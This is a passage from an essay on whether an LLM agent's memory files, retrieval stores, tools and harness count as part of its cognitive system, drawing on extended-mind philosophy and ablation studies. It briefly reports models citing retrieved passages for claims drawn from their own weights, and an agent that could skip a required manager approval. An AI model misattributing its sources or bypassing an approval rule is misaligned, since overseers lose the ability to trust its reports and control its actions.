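In a larger network, the variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables it directly depends on), its children (those that directly depend on it) and its children's other parents. For example, the calculator's sum depends on both the amounts in the model's request and whether the calculator is faulty. The amounts and the fault are unrelated, but if an engineer sees a sum of 4,620, learning that the calculator adds 10% changes her estimate of the amounts. The fault therefore belongs to the request's blanket.

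The children in a blanket can cause similar problems. A log that records "EUR" after each answer in euros failed the earlier contrastive test because editing it doesn't change the answer. It still belongs to the answer's blanket because it is evidence about the answer. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that loose definitions of the blanket obscure this difference between observing and intervening. It suggests that the blanket lies "in the eye of the beholder", since anyone who wants to work out the effects of their own actions must represent where they end.

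The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues go further and treat a Markov blanket as an organism's real boundary. According to their free energy principle, living things persist by keeping themselves in states that are unsurprising for them, such as a body temperature of around 36.6°C for a human. The blanket's sensory states carry influences inwards, and its active states carry them outwards. The standard example is the membrane of a cell.

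A language model fits this picture well. The input text corresponds to the sensory states and the output tokens to the active states. In a single call with fixed weights, whatever produced the input text can affect the output only through that text.

### Which blanket?

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston's use of Markov blankets needs more support than the mathematics provides. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be features of the system being modeled. Pearl blankets are well established but don't show where a mind ends. Friston blankets could help show this, but only with extra philosophical premises, and the conclusion would then depend mostly on those premises.

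Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, replies that blankets can be actual boundaries of systems rather than mere tools. Facchin, in *Extended predictive minds*, accepts this for the sake of argument but still denies that we can use blankets to determine whether the mind extends. He believes it does, so he isn't defending a boundary at the skull.

One of his reasons is that there are too many Markov blankets. Friston's followers find them around cells, organs, organisms and even the whole biosphere. Language models have the same problem. In a standard design, each layer works only on the states that the previous layer produced, so an engineer who knew all the states at one layer would learn nothing more about the output from the earlier layers. Each layer could therefore mark a boundary, in addition to those around the model and the whole agent. We need another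 criterion to choose among these boundaries, and that criterion then determines where the cognitive system ends.

Many writers in this tradition draw the boundary according to their explanatory interests, much as Pöyhönen does. Facchin objects that whether the mind extends is a fact about the mind, which can't depend on what interests us. Studying only the hippocampus doesn't show that the mind is the hippocampus. This objection has less force against Pöyhönen, who doesn't claim to discover such a fact.

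Facchin also thinks the method is circular, because a blanket is always the blanket *of* some variable, which we have to pick first. In a well-known simulation, Friston let particles interact in a "primordial soup" until they formed a cluster. He identified the eight most densely coupled particles as the internal states and then worked out their blanket, so he had already located the system by density of interaction, which is close to Hutchins's criterion.

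The result also depends on which variables the graph includes. A graph of the causes of depression might include divorce and unemployment, which could then end up in the blanket around a person's mind. Facchin finds it unintelligible to say that being jobless is part of the boundary between the mind and the world. If an engineer graphing the invoice agent omits the window and draws an arrow straight from the file to the answer, the file becomes part of the answer's blanket. To draw the loop, she would also need a separate window variable for each of the three calls, because Bayesian networks, the kind Pearl used, can't contain cycles.

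Some defenders add the rule that the right blanket is the one around whatever keeps surprise low over the long run. Jakob Hohwy uses this rule to draw the boundary at the nervous system, while Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein use essentially the same rule to include external resources. Facchin argues that it includes far too much. Clothes and the liver both help keep people at 36.6°C, and most people keep their liver for life, but neither does any thinking. The rule would presumably include a data centre's cooling system for the same reason.

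### The window, the file and the whole run

For a single call, the context window is the best candidate for the boundary. Everything the model receives from outside comes through it as text, and an engineer can read all of it. But a system bounded this way lasts for only one call, and totaling the invoices takes more than one.

The notes file is a weaker candidate for the boundary. If nothing else changes between sessions, it may be the only route by which Monday's run affects Tuesday's. An engineer who has read the file would then learn nothing more about Tuesday's answer by studying Monday's run. But this only separates earlier runs from later ones. The file doesn't separate the agent from its surroundings, because during a run the invoices and the calculator's sum reach the model by other routes.

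The whole process is the better candidate if we want to explain how the agent totals invoices, since it includes all three calls and the calculator. In the simple run, little crosses its outer edge besides the task, the invoices and the answer. If the agent also retrieved hundreds of pages through web search, as much text might cross the outer edge as passes between the agent's parts. The gradient around the agent would then largely disappear, even if the same components still produced the totals.

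## Retrieval and memory: when stored text is part of the system

We can't tell from the amount of stored text a model receives whether that text made any difference to its answer. The model may have answered from its weights and would have done just as well with an empty store. This can happen in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input.

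Smart, Clowes and Clark built a RAG system and asked whether it was an extended cognitive system (*ChatGPT, extended*, 2025). They named it Digital Andy because its store holds the works of Andy Clark, who also co-wrote *The Extended Mind*.

### From 58 publications to a prompt

Digital Andy works in six steps:

1. *Chunk.* Smart and colleagues extracted the text of 7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited volumes, almost 980,000 words in all, and split it into pieces called chunks. They made one set of 7,931 paragraphs and another of 1,086 longer sections.
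2. *Embed.* A separate model converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.
3. *Store.* They saved the chunks and their embeddings in an online database.
4. *Search.* When a user types a question, the application gets an embedding for it from the same model and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings.
5. *Insert.* The application puts these chunks into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction to use the retrieved information.
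6. *Generate.* The language model receives the prompt and writes an answer.

The first three steps happen once, and the other three happen for every question. If $q$ is the embedding of the question and $c$ the embedding of a chunk, the distance between them is

$$d(q,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{1536} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

and the application retrieves either the 20 closest paragraphs or the 5 closest sections. An earlier project, DigiDan, trained GPT-3 further on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works, so that the information went into the weights instead of a store.

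Digital Andy is old by current standards. Smart and colleagues tested it in December 2023 with a version of GPT-3.5, and the application searched once per question whether or not the model needed it. In many agents now, the model itself requests a search, can search again after reading the results, and may save notes for later.

### Twenty questions in four conditions

Smart and colleagues wrote 20 questions about Clark's work and put them to the same model in four conditions. In two, the application retrieved paragraphs or sections, and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) included an instruction to impersonate Clark. In the other two, they switched retrieval off and used either the impersonation prompt or an ordinary one. They informally judged the model's first answer to each question.

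The table shows results for two of the 20 questions and for an extra one about Clark's cat, Lolo. "Wideware" is a term from Clark's work.

| Condition | What is wideware? | Who is Otto? | Clark's cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs retrieved | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Sections retrieved | Correct | Correct | No sign of a cat |
| No retrieval, ordinary prompt | Unfamiliar term | Remarks on the name's Germanic origins | No sign of a cat |
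| No retrieval, impersonation prompt | Correct | Correct | No sign of a cat |

The example of Lolo the cat shows how much can depend on the first step. One paragraph in a 2003 book mentions Lolo. The paragraph search ranked it first, but the section search missed it, apparently because the embedding of a long section blurs such details. The fact was in the store both times, but the model received it only from the paragraph search.

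The last row surprised Smart and colleagues. The model could explain wideware and identify Otto without the store, so its weights must already have held something about Clark's philosophy, presumably from training. A proper removal test takes out one component and measures the change in performance, so here it keeps the impersonation prompt in both conditions. It shows no difference for these two questions. Someone who compared only retrieval with the ordinary prompt would have wrongly credited the store with both answers, because the system prompt also differs between those conditions.

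### The redundancy problem

The store is less clearly part of the system if the model's weights already hold the information it supplies. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem. Otto needs his notebook because he can't recall the museum's address, but Digital Andy's model could answer some questions about Clark without the store.

They reply with a variation on the original story. Suppose Inga remembers the address but habitually looks it up in a notebook, as Otto does. If she uses the notebook to find the museum, they see no reason to treat it differently from Otto's because she could have managed without it. Likewise, many people who multiply 777 by 999 on paper could do it in their heads, but this doesn't change what happens when they use paper.

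The reply works only if Inga relies on the notebook. If she reads the entry but then ignores it in favour of her own memory, there is no reason to count the notebook as part of her memory. Likewise, the reply applies to Digital Andy only if the model used the retrieved text. Smart and colleagues give two reasons to think it did. Some answers mention the retrieved information even though the prompt asked the model not to. And when asked about the Dark Room Problem, the model connected it with predictive processing, a prominent theme in Clark's work, only if it had the retrieved text.

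Neither reason settles the matter. A model can refer to a source that it didn't use, as later experiments with citations show. The Dark Room answer is better evidence, but the weights fell short on that question, so it doesn't show what happened on the redundant questions, where the weights and the store both had the answer. Smart and colleagues point out that a store of unpublished works would have avoided the problem. They are right, and this is useful for designing experiments, but most document stores overlap to some extent with what a model learned in training.

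### Deleting a note and altering it

The invoice agent can have the same redundancy. Suppose the supplier is a well-known firm, and the model learned in training that the firm bills in euros. The notes file contains the same fact. Suppose also that the model follows the file whenever it lists a currency.

| Notes file | Weights | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "euros" | euros | 4,200 euros |
| Line deleted | euros | 4,200 euros |
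| "dollars" | euros | 4,200 dollars |

Deleting the line does not change the answer, so by the removal test the file plays no part in producing it. The content test leaves the component in place and changes its contents. This test gives the opposite result, because changing the currency named in the file changes the currency used in the answer.

By itself, Pöyhönen's criterion leaves open which of the two tests to use, because "dollars" and a missing line are both alternatives to "euros". If we want to know why the agent answered in euros rather than dollars, the content test fits better, because only the altered line makes the agent answer in dollars. An engineer who wants to know whether she can safely delete the file should use the removal test.

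Philosophers of causation call this the problem of preemption, or backup causes. An assassin shoots and kills a politician while a second assassin waits, ready to fire if the first fails. The politician would have died even without the first shot. A theory that counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it therefore wrongly implies that the first shot did not cause his death. One response is to ask whether the effect would still have happened without the cause if the backup were also disabled. Another is to ask whether changing how the cause happened would have changed how the effect happened.

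Both responses have counterparts in software. To disable the backup, the experimenter can invent a supplier that can't have appeared in the model's training data, so that deleting the line will change the output. The content test corresponds to the second response. But the analogy is imperfect, because the second assassin never fires, while the weights take part in every call, including in processing the note. The file and the weights may both have made "euros" more likely in the original run. So the content test shows that the file can override the weights, but not quite that the file produced "euros" the first time.

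*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much the result of a removal test depends on the choice of questions. In a benchmark of 100 questions about the contents of an agent's memory, 74 concern a fact that a later, made-up update replaced, and 26 concern a fact with no earlier conflicting value. A model with no access to the memory answered none of the 74 correctly but 19 of the 26, presumably from its weights. With the full memory in its context, it answered all 26 correctly. For at least 19 of those 26 questions, a removal test would therefore suggest that the memory contributed nothing.

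The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction, because a removal test could count a text as part of the system even though the model didn't use its content. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, describes a 2024 experiment in which Cheng and colleagues put irrelevant text in front of questions that models could answer correctly. In more than 60% of cases, the models no longer gave the answer they had learned. Removing such a passage would change the answer, but swapping a passage about medieval poetry for one about gardening might not.

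### When the text contradicts the weights

Researchers have run the content test on a large scale by giving models text that contradicts what the models learned. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) defines a knowledge conflict as a case where the context contradicts the answer a model gives without any context.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested six fairly small, older open models on 800 questions each. They found a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the new answer contained the false value, the model had followed the text. If the new answer repeated the original value, the model had used its weights. They discarded cases where neither value appeared or the result was ambiguous.

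Between 84.3% and 98.8% of the remaining answers followed the text, depending on the model. The rest, from 1.2% to 15.7%, came from the weights. Within one family of models, the larger ones generally relied on their weights more often. The result also depended on how far the experimenters moved a date:

| Change to the date | Answers from the weights, 7-billion-parameter model | Answers from the weights, 14-billion-parameter model |
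|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

How the text is altered therefore partly determines the share of answers that depend on the store. A bigger change makes tampering easier to notice, and in about a quarter of its records the largest model gave the altered value but also stated the original and objected to the source. An incomplete alteration also affects the share. When Abbas and colleagues edited the body of each passage but not its title, they found roughly twice as many answers from the weights.

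They also tried to identify these answers by removing passages and measuring how much less probable the answer became. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, deleting one passage at a time scored only between 0.541 and 0.667. The best method compared the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. But Abbas and colleagues conclude that even this method measures what knowledge the model had rather than what it used, which is the same redundancy problem.

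We also can't rely on the model's own citations to show where a claim came from. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims that came from the weights carried a citation to a retrieved passage, although no passage contained the asserted value after the alteration. Digital Andy's references to its retrieved information are therefore weak evidence that it used that information.

More recent models follow a contradicting text even more readily, at least in a simple setting. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, gave five models a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then asked a question about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence in 99.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98.4%. When the models answered first and saw the false sentence afterwards, with their own answer still in the conversation, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models followed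 the false sentence less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 84.6% of the obscure facts and 53.8% of the well-known ones.

Researchers disagree about which of a model's learned facts are hardest to override with text in its context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes over time or is open to dispute predicts this better than the fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered and that the number of edits to a fact's Wikidata entry did not. His questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who wrote a book, which may explain the difference.

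Instructions had the largest effect. With instructions to answer only from the document, the models followed the false sentence almost every time. With instructions to use their own knowledge, they followed it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The sentence was in the context window in both cases. So whether a stored text passes the content test can depend on another component, the prompt, just as the calculator's result depended on whether the model checked its sums.

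*The Library Theorem* (2026) includes a similar dependence in its account of extension. It argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the bare model, rather than the same system with a tool. This holds only if the external store is authoritative, meaning that the agent consults it instead of relying on what the weights hold. On this view, a store could belong to the system with the prompt "use the document" and drop out with the prompt "use your own knowledge". It is strange for a boundary to move this way, but no stranger than a notebook ceasing to matter on days when its owner ignores it.

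### Who starts the search

The second difficulty with Digital Andy is that its model doesn't control retrieval. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the application retrieves the passages and puts them into the prompt before Digital Andy's model runs. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem.

They consider a case in which someone called George looks things up for Otto. If George does so at Otto's request, or watches Otto and anticipates what he will need, the notebook might still be part of Otto's extended memory. But the application doesn't work for the model as George works for Otto. It receives the question, searches the store, calls the model and displays the answer, so every run begins and ends with the application. We could just as well say that the model is part of the application's extended processing as that the application is part of the model's.

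For this reason the paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system. A footnote adds that the authors don't all agree about how important the agency problem is, and that the text gives the lead author's view.

The conclusion depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. Early in the paper, the name means the model combined with the retrieved information, but in the discussion of agency it means the model alone. The model did not decide to search, which seems relevant to whether it has extended itself into the database. But which component started the search hardly matters to explaining why the system described Clark's cat rather than failing to find one. The paragraph about Lolo and the size of the chunks both help explain that. The agency problem is therefore a good objection to treating the model as an Otto, but a poor reason for leaving the database out of the larger system that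 answers the questions.

Smart and colleagues think the case changes when the model starts the retrieval. In active RAG, the system drafts an answer, uses the draft's token probabilities to judge whether the model can answer well unaided, and searches only if it probably can't. This addresses both problems, because the search is less likely to be redundant and the model's own output triggers it. The result can then lead the model to search again, which gives the two-way influence typical of the standard examples of extended minds.

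The distinction between starting a search and receiving its results is still not sharp. If control code reads the token probabilities and applies a fixed threshold, the model triggers the search only in the sense that a person's temperature triggers a doctor's visit. A model that writes out a search request is closer to Otto. In the invoice agent, the model requests the invoices, but the loop inserts the notes file automatically. If starting the retrieval were essential, the invoices would have a better claim to be part of the system than the line about euros in the notes file. This seems backwards, because the invoices are the subject of the task, while the line about euros is something the agent has kept from earlier work.

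### A fact in the store and a fact in the window

A lasting memory file may hold hundreds of entries, only some of which reach the model at any one time. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish information an agent has stored from information that is active, meaning that it is present in a way that can affect the next call to the model. In their example, an agent is supposed to protect people's privacy. If the privacy policy is in a memory store and has not been retrieved, it is available for later but does not influence what the agent does now.

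They also show that it isn't enough for every relevant fact to become active at some point. Suppose the invoice agent has a rule that totals above 4,000 need a manager's approval. Let $p$ mean that the rule is in the context window and $q$ that the total is. If $\Diamond$ means "at some step of the run", then

$$\Diamond(p \land q) \Rightarrow \Diamond p \land \Diamond q$$

but the reverse doesn't hold. The rule may be in the window for the first call and drop out to save space before the calculator returns 4,200. Both facts have then been active, but never together, and the agent may deliver the total without asking for approval. Someone who asked it about the rule and the total in separate questions might get two correct answers and conclude, wrongly, that the rule was guiding its work.

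Perrier and Bennett turn this into two scores. The weak score is the share of stretches of activity in which every required item is active at some step. The strong score is the share in which all the items are active at the same step, so it can never be higher than the weak score. Neither score shows that the model used the items, so the scores can show which facts were in a position to pass a content test, but not which would have passed.

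In an experiment in *Memory in the Loop*, the gap between storage and activity accounts for nearly all the errors. Early in a six-turn conversation about a trip, the user mentions five constraints, such as being vegetarian, and at the end asks the agent to list them. The agent sees only the last four messages, which no longer include the constraints. The experimenters ran four models from the GPT-5 family five times in each condition.

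| Condition | Constraints recalled out of 5, averages for the four models |
|---|---|
| No memory, no warning | 0 |
| Warning that earlier messages disappear | 0 |
| Instruction to restate every constraint in each reply | 5.0 |
| Tools for saving to a store and searching it | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| The same tools, with code that blocks duplicate entries | 4.8 to 5.0 |

When the agents had the tools, the store kept everything they saved. But they often saved the same constraint several times in different words, then searched only once, and the search returned at most eight entries. Duplicates pushed other constraints out of the results. In all twenty runs, the final answer contained all the constraints in the search results and no others.

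The last condition nearly isolates the effect of the store's contents. The code silently dropped any duplicate and still reported "saved", so the conversation looked the same to the model and only the contents of the store differed. For GPT-5.5, this raised the average from 4.0 to 5.0, so the store's contents explain why the agent listed five constraints rather than four. In a later rerun, three of the four models reproduced their scores, while the smallest did worse because it sometimes saved facts but never searched for them.

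Despite these results, *Memory in the Loop* doesn't count the trip store as extended working memory, because the agent consults it only when the model chooses to search. It reserves that description for a second experiment, in which an agent worked through 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates of earlier ones. Before each investigation, ordinary code checked a store for an equivalent earlier investigation. The experimenters limited checking to 100 milliseconds per turn and tested the effect of slowing the store down. With no added delay, the agent repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. With 30 milliseconds added to each check, it repeated about 4, and with 110 milliseconds, when no check fit within the limit, it repeated 7.2 on average.

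The delay changed how often the code could query the store, but not what the store returned. The experiment is therefore a removal test in small steps, and the effect depends on the 100-millisecond limit the experimenters chose. A conventional design that copied the store's contents into the window at the start of each turn also did well, with about half a repeated investigation on average. One of the paper's authors develops the fast store used in the tests, so he has some stake in the conclusion that speed matters.

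This account of extension conflicts with Smart's. He excludes Digital Andy's store because the application consults it automatically. *Memory in the Loop* includes the alert store for the same reason, since code that checks every time satisfies Clark and Chalmers's requirement of constant use better than a model that may fail to check. The two views are about different systems. Automatic checking makes the store a dependable part of the assembled agent but does little to make it the *model's* memory.

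### Do the files hold beliefs?

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the assembled agent can have beliefs, as part of a larger argument that some AI systems may have lives that go well or badly for them. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues populated in 2023 with agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent had a "memory stream", a file of English sentences about what it had observed, concluded and planned. Software selected relevant entries and passed them to the model, which wrote the agent's next plan.

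Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory stream that express them. They treat desires as sentences too. For example, one agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend this on several theories of belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Interpretationists ask whether treating the agent as a believer makes good sense of its behaviour. Representationalists require an internal item with the right content and causal powers, and an English sentence that shapes an agent's plans seems to have both. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the answer is different on some theories,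 including those that require conscious experience or a close match with human psychology.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, reject this view. They argue that external memory is just more context and changes nothing in the model itself. The model's output may contradict the record, and several agents can share one store, which makes it hard to decide whose memory it is. They conclude that language agents have no mental states in any traditional sense, with or without memory files, and that observers infer an agent's apparent state of mind from its outputs.

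That last point won't persuade an interpretationist, who thinks that observers attribute beliefs to people in much the same way. It also isn't obvious that a belief has to change the model. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view, the believer is the whole agent, so writing a sentence in its file changes the believer. The sentence would stay in the file even if an engineer replaced the model.

The complaint about contradictory output is more serious, because a sentence that doesn't reliably guide the agent lacks the causal role that a belief needs. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* gives a good example in its questions about 74 updated facts. With the full memory in its context, the model gave the current value for only 11 of them. When a keyword search limited the retrieved text to 64 tokens, it did so for 19. Both the old and new statements were in the context every time. If each sentence in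 the file is a belief, the agent believed both. People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs too, but someone who learns that a friend has moved usually stops going to the old house.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a sentence counts as a belief only because of how the rest of the system processes it. They say that the Smallville agents' sentences get their roles from the program around them. But then, to find out what an agent believes, we need to read its file and also know which entries the software retrieves and what the model does with them.

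The tests give different results for the redundant line about euros, and so do the theories. If an engineer deletes the line, the agent still answers in euros, so a dispositionalist should say that its belief hasn't changed. A representationalist has to ask whether the weights also represent the same fact, which the engineer can't learn by reading the file.

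## Tools and control code: measuring what each component contributes

Engineers who build agents seldom ask whether a file holds a belief. They ask whether a component is worth its cost, and they usually find out by taking it out and running the same tasks again. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, write this removal test as

$$\Delta_i = \Phi(\mathcal{H}) - \Phi(\mathcal{H}_{-i})$$

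where $\Delta_i$ is the contribution of component $i$, $\Phi$ is performance on a fixed measure, $\mathcal{H}$ is the whole scaffold, and $\mathcal{H}_{-i}$ is the same scaffold without the component or with a neutral substitute in its place. Suppose the invoice agent totals 90 batches out of 100 correctly, but only 50 when an engineer takes away its calculator. The calculator's contribution is then 40 points.

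### When the subtraction works

The subtraction isolates the calculator's contribution only if nothing else changes, which is hard to arrange. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a tool's description takes up space in the prompt before the agent starts work, and that an agent with a tool may also get a different prompt or more retries. If several of these change at once, the difference in scores measures their combined effect.

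Jarmak also checks whether the agent used the component. In her benchmark, one task looked ideal for testing a tool, but the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool. She removed the task from the comparison because both versions of the agent had in effect received the same treatment. Engineers have to set a rule for excluding such tasks before they see the results, or they could drop tasks until the version they prefer comes out ahead.

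Even a clean measurement of what a component contributes applies only to the configuration tested. For example, a retriever may help an agent only because a summariser shortens the retriever's output. Removing the retriever then shows what it adds when the summariser is present, but not what it would add without one.

How well an engineer can measure a component's contribution also depends on how she built the agent. Jung and Son distinguish *layered* scaffolds, in which each component is a separate piece of software with its own inputs and outputs, from *bundled* ones, in which a single prompt asks the model to track what it knows, plan, check its work and revise. An engineer can disconnect a calculator from a layered scaffold without changing the other code. If she deletes the sentence about planning from a bundled prompt, she also changes the text the model uses for every other job, and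 the model may go on planning anyway. Jung and Son conclude that contributions are well defined if and only if each component sits outside the shared context. This is slightly too strong, because she can still measure the effect of deleting the sentence, though that effect may differ greatly from the contribution of planning.

### A Battleship player with hardly any language model

Jung and Son built a layered scaffold for a version of Battleship. The player has 40 shots to sink ships that cover 14 cells of an 8 × 8 grid, and can ask up to 15 questions about where they are. Reports of hits and misses are sometimes wrong. The scaffold has four layers:

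- **Belief tracking.** A program maintains 500 possible arrangements of the ships, updates them after each report, and fires at the cell most likely to contain a ship.
- **Planning.** The program looks one step ahead at each possible shot or question and chooses the one that should narrow down the arrangements most.
- **Reflection.** The program tracks how well its predictions turn out. If its confidence stays low, it switches to one of several preset changes of strategy.
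- **Revision by a model.** The same low confidence can trigger a call to a small language model, which may write the change of strategy itself.

Each version played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards. Jung and Son also let several language models play without any of these layers.

| Player | Turns with a model call | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 0% | 50.0% | 37.1–62.9% |
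| Belief tracking and planning | 0% | 74.1% | 61.1–83.9% |
| The same with reflection installed but switched off | 0% | 57.4% | 44.2–69.7% |
| The same with reflection switched on | 0% | 55.6% | 42.4–68.0% |
| All four layers | 4.3% | 53.7% | 40.6–66.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0–6.6% |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 100% | 29.6% | 19.1–42.8% |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 100% | 77.8% | 65.1–86.8% |

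Planning raised the win rate by 24.1 percentage points without calling a language model. The intervals for the first two rows overlap between 61.1% and 62.9%, although Jung and Son say they do not. An overlap this small is compatible with a real difference. A simple comparison of 27 wins with 40 gives a p-value of about 0.01, but it treats the games as independent when they come from only 18 boards.

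The 24.1 points measure the effect of adding planning to the simplest version, and nobody tested removing it from the fullest version. That could have a different effect, because the win rate fell from 74.1% to 57.4% when Jung and Son installed the reflection layer but left it switched off. The layer also included new rules for asking questions, and the average number of questions per game fell from 11.9 to 8.0.

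The last two scaffolded rows come closest to a removal test of the language model. The agent won 29 games with the model and 30 without it. The setting that triggers a revision also seems to differ between these rows, but there is no sign that the model helped the agent win.

An explanatory criterion can therefore put the language model at the margin of the system. The planning code explains why the agent wins 74% of its games rather than 50%, and neither version contains a language model. In this agent, ordinary software accounts for nearly all of the difference between winning and losing. Pöyhönen's criterion gives the model no special status, although people tend to picture it as the thinker and the scaffold as its equipment.

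The same table contains a system with the opposite structure. GPT-5 mini won about as often as the planning code, while Llama-4-Scout never won under the same conditions, so the difference between those two players is due entirely to the model.

There are good reasons not to generalise from the Battleship agent. It played only Battleship, which suits exact probability calculations unusually well. Its language model was small, and Jung and Son did not try GPT-5 mini in its place. The results also varied with the number of games. The version with the model won 61.1% of the first 18 games, against 50.0% for the version without it, but that advantage had disappeared by 54 games. The 4.3% figure measures how often the agent consulted the model, not how much influence the model had, and even rare consultations may determine whether the agent wins.

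A component's average effect can hide its influence on individual games. Switching reflection on changed a measure of targeting accuracy by only −0.001 on average, but the change ranged from −0.148 to +0.140 across individual boards. In one game, the agent changed strategy three times and won with reflection on, but ran out of shots with it off, so reflection explains why it won.

### Real plans, nonsense plans and a late check

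Removing a plan from a prompt takes away its information but also shortens the prompt. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) separated these effects using agents that handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop, such as returns and order changes. Some agents received a plan written for the task in advance, while others received a sham plan of the same length, made by shuffling words from the shop's policy.

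Over 265 matched pairs of runs, agents with real plans succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often than agents with sham plans, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. Agents with sham plans did about as well as agents with no plan, so the gap probably didn't arise because the sham plans confused them. The result is still fragile, because it pools four models and the interval includes zero if we leave out either of the two that gained most. There is also no record of what the plans' author knew when writing them, so some plans may have contained information an ordinary planner wouldn't have.

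Zhang and colleagues also tested a verifier, an extra call to the same model at the end of a run. It reads up to eight recent messages and accepts or rejects the result. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. It cut the share of runs that ended with the system accepting a wrong result from 57.2% to 21.0%.

But whether the verifier contributes anything depends on what we measure. It runs after the agent has finished and can't undo a mistaken refund, so it has no effect on whether a customer's order ends up right. It is, however, the main reason the system rejects a wrong result rather than accepting it.

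This also gives a rough idea of how noisy such comparisons are. Agents with the verifier got 40.2% of results right, and agents with no added components got 37.9%. The verifier can't have produced this 2.3-point gap, though someone running a careless removal test would attribute it to the verifier. The gap must come from chance or from small differences in which runs the researchers completed.

The agent with every component had a success rate of 35.9%, compared with 48.1% for planning alone. These rates are weak evidence that the extra components did harm, because they come from 142 and 237 runs that Zhang and colleagues did not match.

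### Skills that help and skills that hurt

Engineers also give agents *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work. A short description of each skill stays in the context window, and the full instructions enter it only if the agent opens the file.

Estimates of how much skills help vary widely. *SkillsBench* is a collection of tasks for testing them. A survey, *SoK* (2026), reports that skills selected by people raised the average pass rate on *SkillsBench* from 24.3% to 40.6%, but lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks. *SkillsBench* (2026) lists one task where the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. In a cybersecurity experiment, *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) found a gain of 8.9 points with a 95% interval from −6.8 to 24.6, so the skills may have had no effect.

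Jarmak's review singles out a comparison that separates the gains and losses within such averages. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) gave 486 office tasks to three combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for 5,832 runs in total. Compared with the runs without skills, the libraries turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains.

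Tank and Nama tested each combination with three libraries on two sets of tasks, for a total of 18 comparisons. Only three remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing. All three were for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks, where its pass rate rose from 70.2% to between 81.1% and 82.1%.

Some of the losses came from misreading the source. One task asked for the difference in American spending on public works between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, an agent subtracted 407 from 549 and correctly answered 142. With skills, it followed instructions for navigating the documents, used 949 instead of 549, and correctly subtracted 407 to get 542.

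Other answers changed even though the agent never opened a skill. On a question about customs duties, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer, 37.708%, without skills and a wrong answer, 38.757%, with each of the three libraries. Two of the skill descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", and Tank and Nama suspect these words were enough to shift the answer, an effect they call *osmosis*.

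A skill's description can affect the model's output without anything executing. This is a problem for Jarmak's usage check, which rests on the principle that "a component that never executes cannot explain the result". The principle still holds if we treat the description and the full instructions as two components. Tank and Nama recommend testing them separately, using three conditions: no skills, descriptions only, and descriptions with instructions.

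The evidence for osmosis is weaker than it looks, however, because Tank and Nama ran each condition only once. GPT-5.4 mini opened a skill file on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks, yet each library produced 28 to 30 gains and 23 to 27 losses. We'd expect nearly equal numbers if the descriptions did nothing and the answers varied from run to run. Agreement among the three libraries doesn't rule this out, because all three were compared with the same single run. The customs case would also look the same if Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually answers 38.757% and was right once by luck.

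A skill's measured contribution also depends on what replaces it in the test. *SkillEvolBench* (2026) includes a condition that gives the agent the raw record of its earlier work instead of the skill distilled from it. Across ten model configurations, agents often made better use of the raw record. A skill may therefore seem valuable when compared with nothing, yet be less useful than the record it came from. For this reason, Jarmak recommends testing any memory system under at least three conditions: with the distilled memory, with the raw record and with neither.

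### Why the contributions don't add up

Return to the invoice agent that scores 90 with its calculator and 50 without it. Suppose an engineer also tests the retrieval of invoices and measures every combination:

| Components | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Retrieval alone | 50 |
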